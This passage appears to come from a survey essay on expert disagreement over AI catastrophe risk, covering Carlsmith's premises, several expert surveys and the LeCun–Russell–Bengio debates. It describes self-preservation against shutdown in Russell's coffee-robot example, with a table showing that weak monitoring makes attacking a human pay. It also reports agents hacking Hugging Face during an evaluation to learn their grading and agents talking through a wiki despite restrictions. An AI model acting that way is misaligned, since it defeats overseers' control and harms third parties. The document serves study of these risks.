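| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Soares combined some of the claims. His 95% for alignment difficulty assumes only feasibility, and his second 95% covers every step from deploying misaligned systems to catastrophe. The computer scientist's figures for feasibility and catastrophe may reflect an ambiguous answer and a misunderstanding.

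Soares's overall estimate is nearly four million times Thorstad's. Most of the gap between Thorstad and Carlsmith comes from two claims. Carlsmith's estimate is 400 times Thorstad's for alignment difficulty and 80 times Thorstad's for disempowerment. Thorstad wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence and doubted that any loss of power would be permanent.

Eight other reviewers estimated all six probabilities, and their products run from 0.4% to 44%. No single premise explains why the products differ. Taking logarithms turns each product into a sum, so the variation can be divided among the premises. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment each account for about 25%, feasibility for 20%, damage for 17%, catastrophe for 11% and incentives for only 2%. These shares are rough because there are only eight reviewers. For example, leaving out the software engineer, who gave damage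 only 10%, lowers damage's share to about 11%.

Lifland's product, for example, is 74 times Garfinkel's, although they differ by more than a factor of three on only one claim. Lifland's figure is five times Garfinkel's for alignment difficulty, 2.7 times for disempowerment, 2.2 times for feasibility and 1.8 times for damage. Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power. Lifland expected alignment to be harder and gave more weight to the danger of having many developers.

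Few of the reviewers were machine-learning researchers. Nanda was one, the engineer worked on an AI research team, and the anonymous academic was a computer scientist. Levinstein, Tarsney, Thorstad and Wallace are philosophers, and most of the others worked on AI forecasting, strategy or governance. Nanda and the engineer both rated alignment difficulty well above Carlsmith's 40%. The engineer's total was low because they expected warnings and corrections to prevent very costly failures. The computer scientist expected great damage but saw hardly any chance of disempowerment. The engineer and the computer scientist therefore mainly doubted premise 5.

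Progress in AI since these reviews has made it much more likely that highly capable AI of this kind is feasible. If feasibility became certain and the other figures stayed the same, Wallace's estimate would rise from about 2% to 17%, but Garfinkel's only from 0.4% to 1.4%. Much of Wallace's doubt was about feasibility, while Garfinkel had several other reasons for doubt. Aschenbrenner, who gave feasibility by 2070 only a 25% chance, seems to have changed his mind since, judging by his essay "Situational Awareness".

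Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, well below his overall estimate of 65%. He and Soares both distrusted estimates built from many stages. Soares preferred to ask how many things must go right for humanity to survive.

### Which catastrophe specialists expect

Carlsmith's reviewers judged one route to catastrophe, AI that seeks power. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked which route was most likely. In August 2020 they contacted 135 researchers at organisations that work on AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) responded. Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, then divide 100% of the probability among five threat models (specific accounts of how it happened) and "other scenarios".

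- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and people permanently lose control to them.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
- AI makes a war between humans catastrophic.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

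The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for other scenarios it was 20%. Individual respondents had stronger opinions than these medians suggest. Of the respondents, 64% gave at least three of the scenarios 10% or less, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

Clarke and colleagues measured the disagreement as the average distance of answers from the mean. These averages were between 9 and 18 percentage points, compared with about 28 if respondents had split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different scenario. Most respondents were also unsure of their own answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

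The three threat models involving misaligned AI had a median combined probability of 50%, so a typical respondent who put the total risk at 10% would have attributed about 5 percentage points to misalignment. Many of these specialists knew the loss-of-control argument well, yet about half of their concern was about something else. Some had in mind other scenarios that nobody had described in public, so outsiders could not examine the arguments behind part of their worry.

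Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate of how likely the single hostile system scenario was. Clarke and colleagues cautioned that this might only mean that other scenarios had come to seem more likely.

The definition of catastrophe was unusually broad. A reader pointed out that it would include a nuclear war that happened because nobody had built an aligned AGI in time to prevent it. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear. Some respondents may therefore have used a narrower definition than others.

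*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), published by the nonprofit FAR AI, reports a similar range of scenarios from 17 interviews with safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven interviewees to some degree accepted the scenario in which a misaligned system takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. McLean did not ask everyone every question, so the other eight may not have discussed it, or they may have had no settled view.

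Alex Turner, one of the two who objected, rejected premise 3. He argued that language models had not turned out to be "literal genies" that misinterpret every request. Someone can ask for a short program in a few words and usually get what they had in mind. Turner still thought a takeover was possible, but expected it to happen because a person had asked for it, for example if North Korea obtained a sophisticated system and told it to attack the United States.

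Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% and of permanent, extreme inequality at around 5%. Belrose reasoned that people may no longer be able to avoid poverty by selling their labour once AI does everything better. Gillian Hadfield feared that unreliable AI in banks and courts would destroy the trust they depend on, as a rumour can start a bank run. Daniel Filan imagined an economy that no longer needed people and left them something like a wildlife preserve, perhaps Australia.

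Four interviewees leaned towards general uncertainty, and McLean often had to press people for any concrete story. Holly Elmore thought the lack of a good reason to believe AI was safe justified concern by itself. Her position is coherent, but a person can hold it without accepting any particular premise.

McLean chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, so the seven-to-two split is not an estimate of the field's views. Everyone McLean approached was at least somewhat persuaded that AI posed an existential risk, so the sample had no outright sceptics. It also lacked some of the most worried specialists, because nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available.

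### AI safety leaders in February 2026

People who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, gave much higher estimates of the risk than ordinary machine-learning researchers. The organisers surveyed them beforehand, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Conference authors in 2023 gave a median of 5% for a similar outcome with no deadline.

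Respondents agreed that the risk is high, but their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave at least 70%. They also interpreted the question differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which that person thought might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. These two disagreed with the usual argument on premise 6, which concerns whether the outcome is catastrophic, or at least on what "disempowerment" means.

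The median respondent saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. The organisers defined AGI as AI that can do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who expected AGI earlier tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

When the organisers asked which dangers deserved more resources, 43 of the 59 respondents chose human takeovers that AI makes possible, such as a permanent authoritarian state. Concern about these takeovers does not support premises 3 and 4, because AI that obeys a dictator does not need to be misaligned. On average, respondents slightly favoured spending less on takeovers by misaligned AI, although those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more. The question was about changes to current spending, so someone could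 consider misaligned AI the greatest danger and still think enough was already spent on it.

A critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, then recommended memos by prominent members of the same group before asking attendees for their opinions. One of the organisers agreed that the invitations favoured certain views, but said that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. The choice of attendees matters more for the 25% than the recommended reading does, because people who think the risk is negligible rarely become leaders in preventing it.

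Even this group disagreed about premise 3. In memos for the meeting, some attendees argued that alignment might be solvable and that developers had substantially reduced worrying behaviour in recent models. Others thought current models were already misaligned enough to threaten humanity's existence if they were more capable.

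## Public disputes between leading researchers, and attempts to find what divides them

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio are now deeply worried that this work could end humanity, but Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) that LeCun is not worried "at all".

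The views of three prize-winners, two of them worried, are poor evidence of how many researchers are worried. The three are famous for their inventions, and reporters quote them because they have strong opinions. Researchers who put the risk at 3% and aren't sure why rarely make the news. The prize-winners also have commitments to defend. LeCun runs a company, AMI Labs, that is developing an alternative to language models, and Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI without goals of its own. Their disputes are still useful because they answer each other's arguments by name, which survey respondents never do.

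### Hinton, Bengio and Russell

董's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* ("Will AI really destroy humanity?") reports that in September 2026 the BBC asked Hinton whether the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was above 10%. He replied that 10% was not unreasonable, but that the risk is very hard to estimate because people have never created anything that might be more intelligent than they are. He thought AI could launch devastating cyberattacks or design dangerous viruses, and would have countless ways to wipe people out if it wanted to. Developers therefore have to find out how to make AI that does not want to, he said.

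Hinton is confident in premise 1, that people will be able to build very capable AI, partly because of how he compares digital models with brains. Since leaving Google in 2023, he has argued that thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share it by combining their internal settings. People can only tell each other what they know, which is much slower. He also accepts premise 4, and expects any intelligent agent to adopt the intermediate goals of staying in operation and gaining more control. In 2025 he suggested giving AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her baby, because a baby's control over its mother was the only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

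Bengio gives a more specific account of how wrong goals would arise in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), tracing them to two stages of training. A model first learns to imitate text written by people who were pursuing goals, and self-preservation is a common theme in that text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for correct answers, for completing tasks with software tools, and for behaviour that human raters approve of. Rewarding approved behaviour is meant to align the model, but raters can be flattered or deceived, so a model may learn to please them instead of being honest. Bengio expects such misbehaviour to become more severe as models become more capable, unless developers change their training methods.

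Hinton assumes that AI will have wants and proposes giving it the right ones. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025), Bengio instead proposed a "Scientist AI" designed to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. Developers could use it to check what other systems were about to do. If the design worked, premise 2 would be false of the Scientist AI itself.

Stuart Russell attributes the risk to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective to pursue as well as it can. He wants machines to be uncertain about what people want. An uncertain machine can treat a person reaching for the off switch as evidence that it is doing something wrong, which gives it a reason to allow the shutdown, whereas a machine certain of its objective would learn nothing from the gesture. Language models have no hand-written objective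 of the kind Russell originally criticised, but in talks since 2023 he has argued that they may acquire human goals by imitating human writing. Bengio argues much the same.

Bengio, Hinton and Russell all accept every premise in some form, but each would change a different part of the system. If Bengio's Scientist AI proved too weak to compete with ordinary agents, Hinton's and Russell's proposals would be unaffected. Bengio also worries that, even without misalignment, a greedy or reckless person could deliberately release dangerous AI, a point he was already making in 2019.

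### LeCun, Ng, Mitchell, and Narayanan and Kapoor

LeCun does not reject premise 1. In an interview with James Manyika of Google, he had no doubt that machines will one day match human intelligence in every domain (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). In 2025 he thought this could happen within five to ten years, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. That is sooner than 2047, the date AI Impacts respondents gave for a similar milestone. But he denies that language models will match human intelligence. At a conference in February 2026, he said that even the best of them could not match the intelligence of a cat, ThePrint reported.

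LeCun's main complaint about language models is that they cannot plan. He wants to replace them with systems that have a "world model", which predicts how an action will change the world. Such a system could search for a series of actions that leads to the state its user asked for. This is almost exactly what premise 2 describes, so LeCun is trying to build the kind of AI that Bengio wants to avoid. But he rejects premise 3. He expects designers to write guardrails into the system's objective, and people to stay in charge even of machines that are better at research than they are.

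He also rejects premise 5. In Seoul in October 2026, he argued that AI improves gradually and in many separate areas, so a superhuman system could not suddenly appear and take over, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* ("Yann LeCun: AI domination of humanity is 'science fiction'"). He thought that, with proper standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft. He described current AI as mostly reproducing existing knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. Those are large exceptions, since software controls much of the world's infrastructure.

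Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, has long considered human-level AI decades away. He has also tested premise 3 informally. In 2023 he gave GPT-4 a pretend function for starting a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and pointed out that people were their main cause. The model never used the function, however he worded the request, and chose options such as a publicity campaign instead. This is decent evidence that GPT-4 did not take instructions so literally that it would kill people to carry them out. We can infer little from it about a model that has a better chance of success, or one that recognises a test.

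In June 2023 Ng and Hinton discussed catastrophic risk and published two points of agreement. Both thought that AI scientists should try to reach a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists have on climate change, and that AI models understand the world. They hoped that settling technical questions, such as whether models understand, would bring researchers closer to agreement on the risks. Their own agreement on that question had not done this, as Hinton remained alarmed and Ng still could not see how AI would cause extinction.

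Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the question is badly posed. In the usual scenario, a machine is intelligent enough to outwit humanity but pursues one goal with no sense of what people meant by it. Mitchell argues that human intelligence is bound up with values, emotions and common sense, and she sees no reason to assume that a machine could be so intelligent without them. Carlsmith's answer, that a system can understand what people want without being motivated to do it, also applies here. There is no superhuman system on which to test either view.

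Mitchell takes AI deception seriously. In a 2025 column in *Science*, she said it comes from the role-playing that models learn from human text and from later training that rewards pleasing answers. She argued that this explains the behavior without attributing human motives to chatbots. Bengio's account is similar, and he too avoids attributing human motives, using words such as "seek" only as shorthand for what training has rewarded. They disagree about what the same causes will lead more capable systems to do.

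Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who criticised the pause letter, set out their general view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but spread over decades and stayed under human control. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species. A critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, quotes them as finding superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They think the amount of power people give a system is what matters, and that companies will not give much to one that has failed at less important work.

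They are confident for a different reason than LeCun, who trusts designers to give AI good objectives. They think some systems will have bad ones, and rely on security measures, laws and organisations to limit the damage.

| Researcher | Very capable AI (premise 1) | Main reason for worry or confidence | Other premises at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Expects it | AI will seek control unless people can make it care about them | Accepts 3 and 4 |
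| Bengio | Expects it | Training with rewards produces goals that nobody chose | Accepts 2 to 5 for agents trained this way |
| Russell | Expects it, but not from scaling alone | Nobody can write down everything people value | Accepts 3 and 4 for machines with fixed objectives |
| LeCun | Expects it, but not from language models | Designers will build in guardrails and correct mistakes | Accepts 2, denies 3 and 5 |
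| Ng | Thinks it is decades away | Models already avoid obvious harm | Doubts 3 |
| Mitchell | Thinks the usual idea of superintelligence is confused | Intelligence may not come without common sense about goals | Finds 3 badly posed |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent | People and institutions can limit what AI is able to do | Accept a weak form of 3, deny 5 |

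Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and another well-known sceptic, barely discusses the premises. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" was a science-fiction term, and described the worried employees of AI companies as naive young people, many of whom were not really engineers. LeCun similarly accuses supporters of effective altruism of "paranoia". Even if both are right about these people's motives, none of the six premises is less likely to be true as a result.

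### The 2019 exchange about fetching coffee

The most detailed public argument about a single premise began in September 2019, when LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) in *Scientific American*. They argued that people dominate one another because evolution gave them that instinct, and that AI never evolved. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where Russell, Bengio and others replied. A later post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, preserves the conversation.

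Russell answered with a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model in which an agent chooses the actions that bring it the most reward on average. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch the agent off, but the agent can press a button that switches off the human first. The agent's best strategy therefore includes pressing the button, even though the agent has no instinct for survival or wish for power. Russell considered the point too simple mathematically to dispute.

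LeCun gave five replies:

1. The robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee.
2. Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave safeguards out of the objective.
3. They would also have to be incompetent to leave themselves no way of changing the objective later.
4. Even a very intelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person.
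5. A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

None of these objections shows an error in Russell's example. The first only limits how long the danger lasts, and does not help with open-ended tasks such as running a company. The second and third are claims that nobody would build such a robot. The last two are about premise 5, whether people could stop it. Zador objected instead that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate, so it would rarely be the best plan for a robot that was not all-powerful. An all-powerful robot, he argued, could protect itself in other ways, for instance by putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

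An example with invented numbers shows how both sides could be right. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and the agent expects these average scores.

| Situation | Leaves the human alone | Disables the human |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's example, with a 1% chance of being switched off | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The same, with a penalty of 0.05 for disabling the human | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| The same penalty, with a 10% chance of being switched off | 0.90 | 0.95 |
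| The same penalty and a 1% chance, but a monitor notices only one attack in ten | 0.99 | 0.995 |

The agent attacks in the first row. LeCun's safeguard stops it in the second, and a 5% risk that people retaliate and prevent the delivery, as Zador suggested, would have the same effect. The safeguard fails in the last two rows because the penalty is too small for the situation or the agent usually escapes it. A penalty of 1,000 points would work in every row, but only for this one action, and the designers would also have to anticipate the agent locking the door, hiding the switch or lying about the time. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, similarly argues that, in modern training, breaking a safety rule can earn more on average than following it when monitoring is imperfect.

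Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher who joined the discussion, asked why anyone would build machines that were not aligned with human values. Russell replied that people do it all the time, citing social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this supported his case because a competent company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective, while LeCun thought it supported his because the company had noticed and corrected the mistake.

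The debate began with premise 4 and ended on premise 5. Near the end, LeCun said he thought the participants agreed that nobody can predict all the effects of an objective, so people must be able to change it and must do so whenever bad effects appear. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system with enough power to threaten humanity's existence and a bad objective that nobody could change. Bengio answered that the more powerful a system is, the more damage each mistake can do and the less time people have to react.

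Bengio also suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. If so, part of the dispute was about how much risk is acceptable. A 0.1% chance of killing everyone amounts to about eight million deaths on average. Two people could agree on the size of the risk but disagree about whether to build the machine.

*Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* concluded that the participants had not significantly changed their minds. Others later tried to establish how general Russell's example was. In 2021 Alex Turner, who disputed premise 3 in McLean's interviews, published theorems with colleagues showing that in many such models the best plan for most possible goals is to keep options open. Suppose that being switched off leads to one final outcome and staying on leaves three others within reach. If an agent's favourite outcome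 is equally likely to be any of the four, the agent has a reason to stay on three times out of four. But developers do not pick goals at random. Thorstad also argues, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, that the leading theorems face five challenges.

### How each side interprets the Hugging Face incident

In 2019 LeCun could still say that essentially no AI system was autonomous. By 2026 companies were using autonomous agents widely, and some had caused incidents. The best-known was in July, when hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) also describes agents that used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions.

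Bengio thinks his account of training predicts these incidents. Nobody told the agents to attack another company, but doing so helped them towards a result that training had rewarded. He also thinks companies' attempts to fix the problem may hide it, because they could select for models that cheat without getting caught. In the abstract of a 2026 talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI* (Bengio), he cited experiments in which deception and self-preservation became more common as models improved at reasoning and planning.

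LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents totally preventable. 董 reports that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, also blamed weak containment rather than an inner drive towards autonomy.

Russell's coffee robot also has no such drive and does exactly what its designers asked, so LeCun's description is compatible with premise 4, at least in the weak form that a system will take harmful steps towards an ordinary goal. The incident also weakens his second and third replies from 2019, which relied on designers being too sensible to leave out safeguards, because one of the world's leading AI companies did leave out adequate ones. The incident supports his point that people can notice and correct mistakes,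 though only after the agents had broken into another company's systems.

Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between these two. They agree with LeCun that this was mainly a failure of security and that known methods would have prevented it. But they don't consider the problem solved, because the same methods may not contain more capable agents. They want more investment in controlling AI, which they expect to achieve more than extra spending on alignment, and want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do. They also reject the assumption that an agent out of control is bound to be catastrophic. They think people should identify particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and build defences against each.

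The incident hardly changed LeCun's views, but it changed Kapoor and Narayanan's a little. They listed what they had got wrong, which is unusual in a public dispute. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model. They had also underestimated how uneven AI's abilities would be, and so how quickly it could become good at something like hacking. All three corrections make premise 5 more plausible. They still believed that dangers will grow gradually enough for people to respond, and pointed out that the agents attracted worldwide attention while they were still bad at hiding what they had done. Bengio would reply that later agents may be better at it.

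### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one in April and May 2023, after its 2022 tournament had shown a large gap between the forecasts of experts and superforecasters. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI, all specialists in the subject, and 11 sceptics, mainly superforecasters. Most participants were not machine-learning researchers. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes the outcome.

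Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The participants read each other's arguments, discussed them and revised their estimates.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
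|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |

After two months, the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. The definition excludes a comfortable life under permanent AI control.

The participants also looked for short-term cruxes, which would be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Based on how participants said they would revise their estimates after each possible answer, learning the answer would on average close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

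This result is disappointing for anyone who hopes experiments will soon settle the dispute. Both groups might still respond to evidence, but they can disagree about what would happen after a given finding. For example, a sceptic may think that self-copying AI would be easy to contain, and a concerned participant may expect the danger to arrive after 2030 whatever evaluators find before then.

The groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Both groups also thought powerful AI was very likely to exist by 2100, so they mostly accepted premise 1. Many sceptics accepted that AI could eventually do enormous harm, but they expected it to take much longer than the concerned group did, giving people more time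 to adapt.

The sceptics' reasons may also differ from those of sceptical machine-learning researchers. LeCun and Ng, for example, base their scepticism on how engineers design and correct systems, whereas a superforecaster may rely more on how rarely new technologies have caused catastrophes.

### Would automated research change the forecasts?

In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters separately how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold, and how likely extreme effects on society would be if it did. People often combine these two claims when they argue about an intelligence explosion.

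They measured progress in effective compute, which combines larger computers with better methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, effective compute has increased fourfold. A threefold acceleration meant that some two-year period before 2029 would contain as much progress as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

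| Median probability | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

The assumption about month-long projects reduced the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5. Nearly all the change came from the superforecasters, probably because the experts already expected AI to reach that level. Results on tasks lasting a day made little difference to either group, since many participants expected AI to beat people at those by 2027.

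The extreme events included a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year, and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. Both the experts and the superforecasters thought these more likely if progress accelerated, but the gap between their forecasts remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. According to METR, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were divided about that, and many expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the most dramatic effects.

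There were only 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily have come out differently. Only five of the eight experts had a relevant degree or research experience in machine learning. Still, as in the adversarial collaboration, better evidence about what AI can do brings people closer together on premise 1 and on the speed of progress, but they remain far apart on whether society would keep control.

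### What the authors of two opposing forecasts agree on

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes companies automating AI research and reaching superintelligence within a few years, with human extinction as one possible ending. Two of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, had given some of the highest estimates among Carlsmith's reviewers. *AI as Normal Technology* appeared the same month, and many readers treated the two as opposites. In November 2025, writers from both teams published a joint essay, "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology", in *Asterisk* magazine.

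They agreed that alignment is an unsolved problem, which is a weak form of premise 3. They also agreed that people should not yet put AI in charge of important decisions or critical systems, that companies should be more open about what they are building, and that governments need the expertise to follow it. Much of their remaining agreement was conditional. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until it can do essentially everything people can do, but that it would stop behaving like one if AI that capable arrived in the next few years.

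The second of these statements is a larger concession from Narayanan and Kapoor than it may seem, because it makes their confidence depend partly on when very capable AI arrives, and the 2026 results in mathematics and software have made an early date more likely. They can still answer that a machine that proves theorems may be bad at running a hospital or a government, and that such institutions adopt new tools slowly.

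The two groups also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. In *AI 2027*, the most dangerous progress happens inside a company, before the public has access to the models. Gradual adoption by hospitals and governments offers no protection at that stage. The Hugging Face incident also began at that stage, during an internal evaluation.
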